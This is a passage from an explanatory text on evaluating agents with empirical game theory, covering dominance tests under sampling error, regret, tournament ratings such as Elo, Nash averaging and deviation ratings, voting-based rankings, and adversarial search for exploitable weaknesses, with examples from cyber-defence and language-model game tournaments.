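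Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, make the loop practical for large games. PSRO approximates each best response by training a neural network with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, against opponents drawn from a target mixture. The user chooses the mixture. Using the equilibrium of the current table gives the double oracle method, weighting all opponents so far equally gives an older method, fictitious play, and using only the newest opponent gives self-play.

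Lanctot and colleagues argued that responses to an equilibrium can be too specialised, and proposed responding instead to a mixture that gives every opponent generated so far some minimum probability. An evaluator with a set of plausible mixtures could go further by training a response to each corner of the set. In the running example, where p can be anywhere from 0 to 1, this training would have produced B.

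Training a new network for every mixture of opponents takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* proposes Q-Mixing, which first learns the value of each action against each opponent. For a new mixture, it needs no further training. It averages those values, weighted by the opponents' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. The averages are exact in games with a single decision but approximate in longer games, because they don't account for what the agent will learn about its opponent. Adding a classifier that predicts the opponent from the current observation gave better results than training directly against the mixture, though the results varied more.

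### When sampling error eliminates the wrong policy

In the auction, the second elimination depends on a difference of 0.1, between 36.9 and 36.8. If payoffs from single games have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.14. A second batch of simulations could easily reverse the order, in which case the bid of 0.5 would not be eliminated. Sampling error of this size is unlikely to change the elimination of 0.7.

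Sampling error does more harm when it removes the only policy that does well against some opponent. Suppose policy P wins far more often than Q against 19 opponents, but against the twentieth P wins 50% of games and Q wins 60%. With 20 games per cell, P will appear ahead against the twentieth opponent about a fifth of the time, and the evaluator will discard Q as strictly dominated. With 400 games per cell, this happens about once in 500 tests.

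Noise can also produce equilibria that do not exist in the true game. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and looked for approximate equilibria among the 27 combinations of single policies. They treated the results from 10,000 samples per combination as the truth. With 100 samples they found many spurious equilibria, and the number fell steadily as they increased the samples to 1,000. An evaluator who keeps only the policies in estimated equilibria may therefore keep the wrong ones.

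### Confidence bounds for dominance

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. If scores lie in a range of width c, the average of m independent games is off by more than h with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mh²/c²). The union bound extends this to a whole table: the probability that at least one of K averages is off by more than h is at most K times as large. Setting this probability equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ and solving for m gives

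m = c²·ln(2K/δ) / (2h²).

With 20 policies and 20 opponents, K is 400. If scores range from 0 to 1, m must be ln(16,000)/0.005, or about 1,940 games per cell, for every estimate to lie within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence.

If two estimates are each off by up to 0.05, their difference can be off by up to 0.10. The evaluator should therefore declare dominance only where the estimated margin exceeds 0.10 in every column. The same threshold works for random mixes, because a mix's estimated score is a weighted average of cells that are each off by at most 0.05. An evaluator can run the linear program for dominance on the estimated table and discard a policy when e is above 0.10, with no further correction for the infinitely many mixes the program searches.

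The cost depends much more on the required precision than on the size of the table:

| Largest error per cell | Margin needed for dominance | Games per cell | Games for 400 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 480 | 194,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1,940 | 775,000 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 7,740 | 3.1 million |

Halving the error quadruples the number of games needed per cell. Multiplying the number of cells by ten raises that number by only about a quarter, because K appears inside a logarithm.

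This test will miss some dominated policies. With errors of up to 0.05, a true margin of 0.15 may look like 0.05, and only a true margin above 0.20 is certain to pass when the bounds hold. The best mix in the running example beats C by 0.4375 on a scale from 0 to 4. To be 95% sure of eliminating C, an evaluator would need about 3,860 games for each of the table's eight cells.

Someone who cannot run that many games can settle for epsilon-dominance. If a mix's estimated payoff is higher than the policy's in every column, by any amount, and each estimate is within 0.05 of the true payoff, then replacing the policy with that mix lowers the true payoff by at most 0.10 against any listed opponent, so epsilon includes the sampling error.

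Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it requires more games than necessary when scores vary little. Wellman and colleagues also describe a bound from Bennett's inequality, which uses the largest variance of any cell. For the 400-cell table, a largest variance of 0.05 would reduce the requirement from about 1,940 games per cell to about 520. For evenly matched games that end in a win or a loss, the variance is 0.25 and Bennett's bound does not reduce the requirement.

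Even bounds that use the variance can be very cautious. In a small auction with 20 games per cell, Bennett's bound guarantees only that errors are at most about 5.63, which is too large to be of much use. Wellman and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They rebuilt the table by drawing 20 scores for each cell at random, with replacement, from the recorded ones, then calculated how much a player could gain by leaving the equilibrium they had found. Across 50 such tables, the gain averaged 0.24 and its 95% level was 0.72, while the true gain was 0.01. An evaluator can bootstrap a dominance margin in the same way, but the result is an estimate, not a guarantee.

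### Stopping the simulations early

Giving every cell the same number of games is wasteful if some policies are obviously bad. But an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as a policy looks dominated is more likely to be wrong. Dividing the permitted risk of error among the checks corrects for this.

If the evaluator of the 400-cell table plans five checks at 1% risk each, instead of a single check at 5%, a cell that needs the full precision of 0.05 requires about 2,260 games instead of 1,940. However, if the bounds hold, a policy that trails another by 0.5 against every opponent is certain to fail a check after about 360 games, so the evaluator can use the remaining simulations for closer comparisons.

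*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) describes a similar procedure for finding equilibria. It draws progressively larger samples and stops estimating any combination of strategies that, with high probability, cannot be an equilibrium. It has to be more cautious when players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single combination is an equilibrium, but all nine can occur when the players randomise at equilibrium.

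*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) improves the test for equilibria in which players randomise. In some cases, its algorithms found equilibria of similar quality with up to 50% fewer simulations than an earlier algorithm that stops sampling a cell only once its estimate is precise enough. These savings help an evaluator who wants equilibria, but one who will later test for dominance against an unknown mixture may still need cells that the new algorithms have stopped estimating.

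Correcting for luck can reduce the computation needed without dropping any cells. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain competition in which a single simulation took seven hours of processor time. Customer demand varied greatly between runs and affected the scores of many strategies. Researchers estimated the effect of demand and adjusted for it, which reduced the number of simulations they needed by up to 50%.

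### Regret inside and outside the table

More simulation makes the payoff estimates in the table more accurate, but it cannot account for policies missing from the table. Regret measured inside the table counts only switches to other listed policies. In the full game, a player can also switch to unlisted ones, so its regret is never smaller and is often much larger.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give a small zero-sum example in which both players have the same three strategies. The names below are new, and the cells show the row player's score:

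| | Plain | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Steady | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bold | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The search starts with Plain alone. Bold is the best response to it, so the table grows to Plain and Bold. Within this table Bold strictly dominates Plain by 3 points, and both players choose Bold at equilibrium with no regret. In the full game, each could gain 2 by switching to Steady. Against Steady, moreover, Plain loses only 0.1 and Bold loses 2, so Bold no longer dominates Plain. (Plain turns out to be a poor strategy anyway, because Steady dominates it.)

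A series of dominance results can look like progress while regret is rising. Wellman and colleagues describe a four-strategy game in which each strategy strictly dominates all the earlier ones. As an evaluator adds the strategies in order, the regret of the table's equilibrium, measured in the full game, rises from 3 to 4 to 5 and falls to 0 only when the last strategy is added.

Wang and colleagues recommend judging a set of strategies by its minimum-regret profile. This profile assigns each player a strategy from the table, or a random mix of them, so that total regret in the full game is as low as possible. Adding a strategy can never raise this minimum regret, because the old profiles are still available. The minimum is zero exactly when the table contains an equilibrium of the full game.

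With only Plain and Bold in the table, the minimum-regret profile has each player choose Bold with probability about 0.59. Each player then has regret of about 1.22, because Steady and Bold are equally good responses to that mix. The total regret is 2.45, compared with 4 when both choose Bold.

The same example shows how an evaluator can misjudge a search method. Fictitious play and the double oracle method both first add Bold. The double oracle method then proposes that both players choose Bold, for a total regret of 4, while fictitious play proposes an even mix of Plain and Bold, for a total regret of 3. Fictitious play looks better even though both methods have found the same strategies. In the next round, fictitious play adds no strategy, but its proposal changes to one third Plain and two thirds Bold, and its regret falls to 2.73. The double oracle method adds Steady, and its regret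 falls to zero.

To avoid this mistake, Wang and colleagues apply the same rule for choosing a profile to every table they compare. In Leduc poker, a small two-player game, they compared the double oracle method with the version of PSRO that keeps every opponent in the target mixture. PSRO appeared clearly better when they judged each method by its own proposals, but there was little difference when they judged both by the equilibria of their tables. Using PSRO's rule for both tables gave PSRO an advantage only later in the search, and a smaller one than the first comparison had suggested.

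Finding the minimum-regret profile is difficult in large games because every candidate requires a new search for best responses in the full game. Where Wang and colleagues could do the search, the results sometimes differed greatly from the table's equilibrium. In one set of five strategies sampled from Kuhn poker, the table's equilibrium had a regret of 0.78 in the full game, compared with 0.30 for the best profile they found.

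A common shortcut is to pool the strategies from several searches and measure regret against the pool. This gives only a lower bound on true regret, and the error can vary with the search method. In a test with exact best responses, fictitious play had the higher true regret but the lower regret against the pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens when one method finds a strategy that exploits the other methods' strategies, while those methods find none that exploits its own.

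### Training attackers against cyber-defence agents

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to agents that defend simulated computer networks. Competitions in this field often rank defenders by how well they perform against the same scripted attackers they trained against. A high rank may therefore mean only that a defender has learned those scripts.

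In the first network, the attacker starts with full control of an ordinary user's computer and tries to reach an operational server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious software, or restore a machine from a clean backup, though restoring lowers the defender's payoff. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The usual double oracle method trains one response for each side per round. Palmer and colleagues allow several training methods per side and add all the resulting policies to the pool, which lets them compare methods and combine the best policies. In this network, they trained defenders with two methods, one adapted from a competition winner and one based on graph neural networks, which process the network as a set of connected machines. They trained attackers with a single method. Each pair of policies played 100 evaluation episodes.

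Training a policy from scratch took about a day, so for the first 20 rounds Palmer and colleagues started from policies they had trained earlier and trained each new one for less time. By the end of those rounds, neither side was finding responses that improved significantly on the equilibrium, where the attacker scored 27.30. They then trained an attacker from scratch with more than three times as many training steps, and it scored 93.05 against the same mix of defenders.

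When they added this attacker to the table and solved it again, the attacker's equilibrium score fell to 29.75. Nobody had yet trained a defender against the new attacker, so the drop came from changing the weights on the existing defenders. This is a good reason to keep a defender even if the current equilibrium gives it little or no weight.

Further attackers found no comparable weakness. Against the defenders' mix from late in the search, two attackers trained from scratch scored 28.6 and 29.5, while those that started from an earlier policy averaged 24 to 25. The final equilibrium score was 29.63. Attackers that start from an earlier policy take less compute to train, but an evaluator who relied only on them would have underestimated how well an attacker could score.

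Training attackers against the defenders also exposed a weakness in the original graph-based defender. An attacker trained specifically against it held it to a score of −117.82, largely by having privileged access to one company machine for about 60% of the time steps, and the defender repeatedly had to restore machines. Against the final mix of defenders, the same attacker mostly stayed in the user network, and the defenders scored −21.96. This attacker was already in the table during the search that produced the final defenders, so the comparison does not show how they would perform against an unfamiliar one.

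The second network required a team of defenders, and each side had two training methods. The original defenders scored −448.24 against an attacker trained to beat them. The best new response to that attacker scored −368.76, partly because it more often blocked traffic to the most valuable parts of the network. After one round, the original defenders had no weight in the equilibrium. The defenders' equilibrium score then changed little, going from −408.67 after the first round to −411.91 at the end. Longer training from scratch produced no better attacker.

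Palmer and colleagues also looked for dominated defenders in the first network's table, because each new policy requires many more simulations. For example, adding two defenders and one attacker to a table of 40 defenders and 20 attackers means filling 82 new cells, or running 8,200 episodes at 100 per cell. After 23 rounds they found no strictly dominated defenders but many weakly dominated ones, including seven graph-based defenders and most of those from the other training method.

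Such results need care because a policy that is weakly but not strictly dominated must tie with its replacement against at least one opponent, and no finite number of noisy games can confirm an exact tie. After 100 episodes per cell, an evaluator can show only that the replacement is worse by no more than some small epsilon. Palmer and colleagues propose occasionally retesting discarded defenders against recent attackers, since a new attacker may make one of them useful again.

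### Attackers that the search cannot produce

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) still uses the loop, training network attackers and defenders in turn. It treats a policy as an approximate best response once training converges or reaches a fixed number of steps. If training stops too early, the attacker may look harmless only because it has not finished learning.

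In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the defending side chooses what each of its agents can see. The search begins with full visibility and adds new visibility settings one at a time. The researchers estimate each new setting's score against every attacker in a fixed set. Using a fixed set avoids the problem of a poorly trained attacker, but it cannot reveal attacks outside the set.

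These two papers study agents built for particular games. The method could also be applied to language-model agents by treating each combination of model, instructions and tools as a separate policy. Wellman and colleagues expect large pretrained models to provide new ways of building game models. The number of games needed may be an obstacle, since at ten cents each, estimating the 400-cell table to a precision of 0.05 would cost about $77,500.

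The confidence bounds would also hold for language models if the games are independent, but they cover only the error from running a limited number of games. They do not cover differences between the simulator and real use, or policies and opponents outside the table. For example, before Palmer and colleagues trained an attacker from scratch, a million more episodes per cell would have measured the existing match-ups almost perfectly but would not have revealed the attacker that scored 93.05.

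## Tournaments: how rankings change with the opponent population

In a tournament, the entrants decide which policies enter the payoff table, whereas in a simulation study the evaluator does. Every entry is both a row (a candidate for first place) and a column (an opponent for the others). Ranking by average score gives every column the same weight, so it evaluates each agent against an equal mixture of the entrants, although nobody has claimed that this mixture resembles the one the agent will meet in use.

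### Adding copies of an entrant

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has three entries: one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each average includes a tied game against the entry itself. If two more people now enter programs that always play scissors, the averages change:

| Entry | Average with one copy of each | Average with three copies of scissors |
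|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.4 |
| Paper | 0 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Rock now beats three of the five entries and loses to one, so it averages (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, even though no strategy has changed. In general, if rock, paper and scissors make up shares r, p and s of the entries, rock averages s − p, paper averages r − s and scissors averages p − r. A contestant allowed to submit several entries can put paper first by adding copies of rock, or scissors first by adding copies of paper. Rankings can also shift this way unintentionally if many contestants start from the same published program.

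A small shift in the opponent population can erase a lead. Rock's lead over scissors in the five-entry pool has a robustness radius of about 0.13, so it disappears if paper's share rises from a fifth to a third.

By Pearce's theorem, adding copies of agents to the pool can never put a strictly dominated agent first. The theorem also implies that any other agent ranks first, or ties for first, under some set of weights on the opponents, and adding enough copies can bring the pool close to those weights.

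### Elo ratings

Many tournaments use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. If agents i and j have ratings r(i) and r(j), the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

In Elo, a lead of 100 points means a predicted win rate of 64%. After each game, an agent's rating changes by the difference between the result and the prediction, multiplied by a constant that is usually 16 or 32. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle where each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Elo ratings therefore depend on the pool of opponents in much the same way as an average win rate does.

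Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A is favoured over B and B over C, then A is favoured over C. If rock, paper and scissors each enter a tournament once, they get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even chance in every match between them, although one side always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar cycle among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network and the other only its policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

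Copies of an agent can distort Elo even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A will beat C in about 78% of games. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the close results against B outweigh the single match-up between A and C.

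### How far real ratings depend on the pool

Rankings in real tournaments can depend less on the opponents than they do in these examples. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a round-robin among ten language models on 22 social games, including negotiation, bluffing and hidden-role games such as Werewolves, and fitted Elo-scale ratings to the 18 competitive games. To check whether the ratings depended on the opponents, the paper refitted each model's rating using only that model's games against the top three, middle four or bottom three models, while holding the opponents' ratings fixed.

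The ratings moved by 8 points on average, which changes win probability by about one percentage point. The ten ratings run from 922 to 1122, so a shift of this size could swap neighbours, especially among the four models between 997 and 1019, but would not reorder the table as a whole. Another check compared each model's win rate against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the rate that Elo predicted. The two were within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases.

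These checks combine 18 games, so opposite effects in different games can cancel out. The ranking changes from game to game. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, came last overall but first in three games. The ranking based only on the economic games had almost no correlation with the overall ranking (0.04). However, that family contains only two competitive games, and its ranking is less reliable than most.

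The schedule also never matched a model against itself. In Werewolves, a few secret werewolves try to survive while the villagers try to identify them. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models, but only 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers. An evaluator who saw only the tournament result would greatly overestimate how well those werewolves would do against competent villagers.

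### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It replaces equal weights with weights calculated from the results themselves:

1. Convert each win rate w to log odds, ln(w/(1 − w)), so that an even match scores 0.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly, known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium.
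4. Rate each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mix.

In the five-entry pool, with scores in place of log odds, the equilibrium gives rock and paper one third each and divides the last third among the three scissors entries. Every agent averages 0 against this mix, as it did before the copies were added. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes a Nash average.

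Nash averaging also works for agents tested on tasks, with the second player choosing the tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, with each game's scores rescaled from 0 to 1. Published results had suggested that the best programs played better than humans, but under Nash averaging the human baseline tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the benchmark contained too many games suited to existing programs and too few that required specifically human skills.

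However, the equilibrium can give most of the tests no weight. Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on eight Atari agents and found that it gave weight to only four of the 54 games, with four agents tied for first. When they added a random player and a human, it again gave weight to only four games, but Breakout was the only one from the original four, and one of the earlier winners dropped out of the tie. Rescaling may account for part of the change, because a new lowest or highest score in a game changes all the rescaled scores for that game.

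In a similar test on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models acting as agents, Nash averaging gave weight to only two tasks. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Nash averaging weights tasks as an adversary would to hurt the agents most, so it suits an evaluator worried about attackers better than one who expects ordinary users.

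Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The weights depend on which agents and tasks the data include, and an evaluator may have good reasons to disagree with those weights. An evaluator who knows that 80% of encounters will be with opponent X cannot include this in the calculation, because submitting X more often has no effect.

The ratings can also jump when the data barely change, as in this version of one of their examples. Agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agent 3 beats agent 1 in 50.5%. All three have a Nash average of 0. If agent 3 instead wins 49.5% of its games against agent 1, all the weight goes to agent 1. Agent 2 then drops from joint first to last, with a rating that corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. An evaluator would need about 10,000 games between agents 1 and 3 to estimate their win rate with a standard error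 of half a percentage point. Discarding agent 2 because of its Nash average would therefore be unwise.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging requires a two-player zero-sum game, because other games can have many unrelated equilibria that lead to different ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs by using coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over all players' choices, which may be correlated, such that no player would gain on average by ignoring it and always playing one fixed strategy.

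The rating of a strategy is the gain from making that switch. If σ(a) is the probability of a combination of choices a, and G(a) is the player's payoff from it, then the gain from always playing strategy s is

gain(s) = sum over all a of σ(a) · [G(s, the others' choices in a) − G(a)].

At equilibrium no gain is above zero, so the best possible rating is 0. Many equilibria usually exist, and the algorithm narrows them down in rounds:

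1. Use a linear program to find the joint distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Give the strategies that stand in the way of any further reduction this gain as their rating, and hold their gains fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

At equilibrium in the zero-sum version of the running example, the agent plays D, which scores 2.5 against both X and Y, and the opponent plays X with a probability p between 0.375 and 0.625. Switching to D, X or Y gains 0 for every such p. Switching to A would gain 4p − 2.5, to B 1.5 − 4p, and to C 2.5p − 2. Setting p = 0.5 minimizes the largest of these three gains, so A and B are rated −0.5 and C is rated −0.75. These ratings equal the policies' average scores against an even mixture of X and Y, minus the value of the game. Nash averaging gives the same ratings, apart from the constant, because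 it uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which here has the opponent playing the even mixture.

Adding a copy of a strategy does not change the ratings, because they depend only on the gains that the linear program can reach, and those stay the same. The copy adds a constraint identical to an existing one, which has no effect. It also allows new joint distributions, but these only divide probability between the original and the copy. By a similar argument, adding an agent that behaves like a random mix of existing ones leaves their ratings unchanged, and the new agent's rating is the weighted average of the ratings of the agents it mixes.

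Deviation ratings also preserve dominance. If one strategy never scores less than another, switching to it gains at least as much as switching to the other under every joint distribution, so its rating is at least as high. The two can tie if the dominance is weak, but if the first strategy always scores more, its gain is larger under every distribution and its rating is higher. If a mix of strategies strictly dominates a strategy, at least one member of the mix must have a higher rating than that strategy. A strictly dominated agent therefore can't rank first, though an agent that ranks last isn't necessarily dominated.

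Marris and colleagues tried the method on LiveBench, a benchmark that tests language models on 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. They set up a game with three players, two of whom choose models while the third chooses a task. Each model player scores the difference between the two models on the chosen task, and the task player scores the size of that difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the models. Plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. The deviation ratings produced a four-way tie for first place. Each of the four stood out on a different task, such as code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The other two were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.)

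This tie is informative for an evaluator who doesn't know the mix of tasks, because it keeps specialists in consideration, whereas a single average would rank some of them below others. It doesn't show which of the four to deploy. An evaluator who expects mostly summarising still has to give that task more weight.

Rankings under Nash averaging and deviation ratings don't depend on how many agents of each kind take part, but they can still change when a kind is added or removed. If all the scissors entries leave a rock-paper-scissors tournament, for example, paper comes first under both methods.

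### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores from different tasks don't need a common scale, so an Atari game with scores in the thousands has no more influence than one with single-digit scores. The method also gives control of the weights back to the evaluator, who can assign extra votes to an important task.

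Under plurality voting, which counts first places, near-copies of an agent can split the vote. The voting rules ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries are immune to this. Maximal lotteries uses the margin by which voters prefer one agent to another as the payoff in a zero-sum game. The game's equilibrium gives each agent a probability of winning. An agent that beats every other by majority vote wins outright, while agents in a cycle share the probability. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the rest.

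An evaluator still has to decide what counts as a vote in a tournament. If each opponent in the five-entry pool casts a vote that ranks the entries by their scores against it, the three copies of scissors form a majority and put rock first. The copies also put rock first in a plain average. If each game instead counts as a vote for its winner over its loser, maximal lotteries give a probability of one third to rock, one third to paper, and one third to the three scissors entries combined.

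All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked Rainbow first among the eight Atari agents. When they added the random player and the human, the order of the original eight hardly changed, unlike under Nash averaging. On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every rule.

They also tested the rankings on games not used to produce them, drawing on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal, with 52,958 human players. In each of 50 random splits, they ranked the players using about 28,000 games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order to their ranking in the other 3,000. Copeland's rule, which is based on head-to-head majorities, made significantly fewer errors than Elo. So did approval voting, which gives a point for finishing in the top two or three. Borda's rule, which awards points for every position, made significantly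 more errors than Elo. So a voting rule does not necessarily predict results better than Elo. The test also held out games rather than types of opponent, so it did not measure how well the rankings hold up against new types.

Votes also discard the size of a win or loss, which can hide dominance. In the running example, the policies rank A, C, D, B against X and in the reverse order against Y, so every pair, including C and D, is tied at one vote each. Yet choosing between A and D by coin toss scores higher than C against both opponents, and D's worst score is far better than any other policy's. In safety tests, where one disastrous failure may matter more than several narrow wins, an evaluator should keep the scores alongside the votes.

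### Which method finds the ranking fastest

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these methods when results arrive gradually. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The error ranges from 0 to 1 and counts both wrongly leaving agents out of the top three and putting pairs in the wrong order. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds with eight agents. The artificial data had 50 tasks, whose rankings of the agents either mostly agreed or varied more widely.

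| Method | Artificial data, similar tasks | Artificial data, varied tasks | 57 Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every result, while the other figures come from versions that recalculate using all the data so far. Soft Condorcet optimisation searches for ratings that contradict as few observed comparisons as possible. It did best on Atari. Elo was reliable throughout, despite its theoretical faults. The plain average was excellent on artificial data but among the worst methods on Atari, so evaluators should be careful about averaging scores across real tasks, even after rescaling them.

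For Atari, the study treated as correct the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings from the 57 individual games, counting every game equally. Nash averaging weights the games unequally by design, so its poor results partly reflect a difference in goals. The comparison is useful to an evaluator who wants a ranking across all the tasks, but it gives little evidence about which agent would be safest against an adversary.

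### Fixed pools and held-out opponents

If the pool changes between tournaments, an agent's rating can rise because it improved or because its opponents got worse. One remedy is to freeze the pool. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 games from past programming competitions at Tsinghua University. Its pool contains 1,920 programs written by human contestants, between 44 and 323 per game, with fixed Elo ratings. AI agents wrote their own programs and tried to climb the rankings.

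Each AI agent could play 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed replays. It could also submit up to 16 versions of its program for evaluation against the whole pool, and its final result was the best rating among them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, using the coding tool Claude Code, came first in six games. None of the seven AI systems came first in the other six, where Opus 5.5's places ranged from second to fifteenth.

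The fixed pool makes these results comparable with one another, but they measure success against opponents that the AI agents could study. Every full evaluation returned the outcome against each opponent, which the AI agent could use to revise its program before the next evaluation. The human programs could not adapt in return. Keeping the best of up to 16 results also favours versions that scored well by luck. A program that ranks first under these conditions may be tuned to this pool and might do less well against a new year's contestants.

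The pool may contain near-copies too. Yang and colleagues count programs, not contestants, so several versions from one person could take up several places.

An evaluator can check whether success carries over by keeping some opponents out of development and using them only in the final test. In the five-entry pool, holding out one copy of scissors tests nothing new, because the agent can still learn from the other two copies. Holding out paper removes the only opponent that beats rock, so agents developed against the remaining entries would learn to play rock and then lose to paper in the final test. The held-out set should therefore contain whole families of related opponents. An evaluator with too few families can generate more, as L-BRDiv does with partners.

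Even a good held-out set only measures average performance against its own members, so an agent that scores well on it can still be easy to exploit. In the five-entry pool, rock has the highest average but loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper. An agent that chooses its move at random averages 0 against any opponent, so none can exploit it. Most of the rock-paper-scissors programs that McCracken and Bowling tested had outscored random play by exploiting predictable opponents, but were exploitable themselves.

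### When a low-ranked agent can go

Paper comes last in the five-entry pool, with an average of −0.4. If the organisers drop it, rock beats all three scissors entries and never loses. Rock now strictly dominates scissors, because rock ties with rock and beats scissors, while scissors loses to rock and ties with scissors. An evaluator who then removed the dominated entries would be left with only rock, which would appear unbeatable. Every step after the first would be correct for the remaining table, but the discarded paper entry beats rock every time.

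The mistake was to treat paper's low rank as evidence about its value as an opponent. Removing an agent's row (the agent as a candidate) and removing its column (the agent as an opponent) are separate decisions. A low-ranked agent can be discarded as a candidate if it is strictly dominated or epsilon-dominated. It can be discarded as an opponent only if some mix of the remaining opponents is nearly as hard for every candidate. An organiser should keep paper as an opponent, even with no interest in deploying it, because rock scores −1 against paper and at least 0 against everything else.

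The organisers can use games already played to check whether an agent can be dropped. They recalculate the ranking without it and compare each remaining agent's worst result before and after. If neither changes by more than the permitted error, dropping the agent is safe for this set of candidates, though a new candidate may need a new check. For a group of near-copies, they should remove the whole group in one trial and all but one member in another. Removing one copy at a time would make each look unnecessary, even if the group were essential.

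Qwen3-1.7B, which placed last overall in He and colleagues' tournament, shows why the check is worthwhile. It ranked first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game in which merchants may smuggle goods and offer the sheriff a bribe not to inspect their bags. Bags that came with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time. As sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of those bags, whereas GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o inspected only 20% and 29%. GPT-5-mini, the overall winner, put contraband in 97% of the bags for which it offered a bribe. Without Qwen3-1.7B, the tournament would have had one fewer sheriff likely to punish this habit.

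Repeated elimination makes the choice of rating more important, because each ranking determines which opponents remain for the next. Marris and colleagues simulated this with eight random policies per player, replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies in each round. After each round, they measured how far the surviving population was from an equilibrium of the full game. Both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. In that game, discarding the policies with the lowest averages did not make the population harder to exploit.

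## Adversarial search: looking for the worst opponent

In an adversarial search, the evaluator freezes the agent, trains or computes an opponent against it, and measures how much the agent loses. Tournament entries and scripted opponents are unlikely to create the situations that a particular agent handles worst, because people enter tournaments to win them and scripted opponents do only what their programmers thought of.

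Freezing the agent makes the search for the worst opponent much simpler. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent environment in which the frozen agent's moves are part of the rules, like rolls of a die. Standard reinforcement learning can then look for the highest-scoring opponent. Palmer and colleagues did this when they trained cyber attackers against a fixed mix of defenders.

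### What a search can prove

Suppose the agent in the zero-sum version of the running example always plays A, and a search finds an opponent that plays X 60% of the time and Y otherwise. A scores 2.4 against this opponent, which is 0.1 below the value of the game, so A's exploitability is at least 0.1. The true figure is 2.5. Any opponent that a search finds gives only a lower bound, because a best response does at least as much damage, and a search that found only X would detect no weakness.

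In most real games nobody knows the value, but an evaluator can do without it if the agent plays both seats. Let v be the value for the first seat, so that the second seat's value is −v. If best responses hold the agent to a in the first seat and b in the second, its average shortfall is

[(v − a) + (−v − b)] / 2 = −(a + b)/2.

The game's value cancels, leaving the opponent's average winnings. A weaker opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on what the strongest opponent would win. They are estimated from simulated games, so they need a confidence interval. An evaluator who trains many opponents and keeps the most successful should test that opponent again on new games, because its first result was partly luck.

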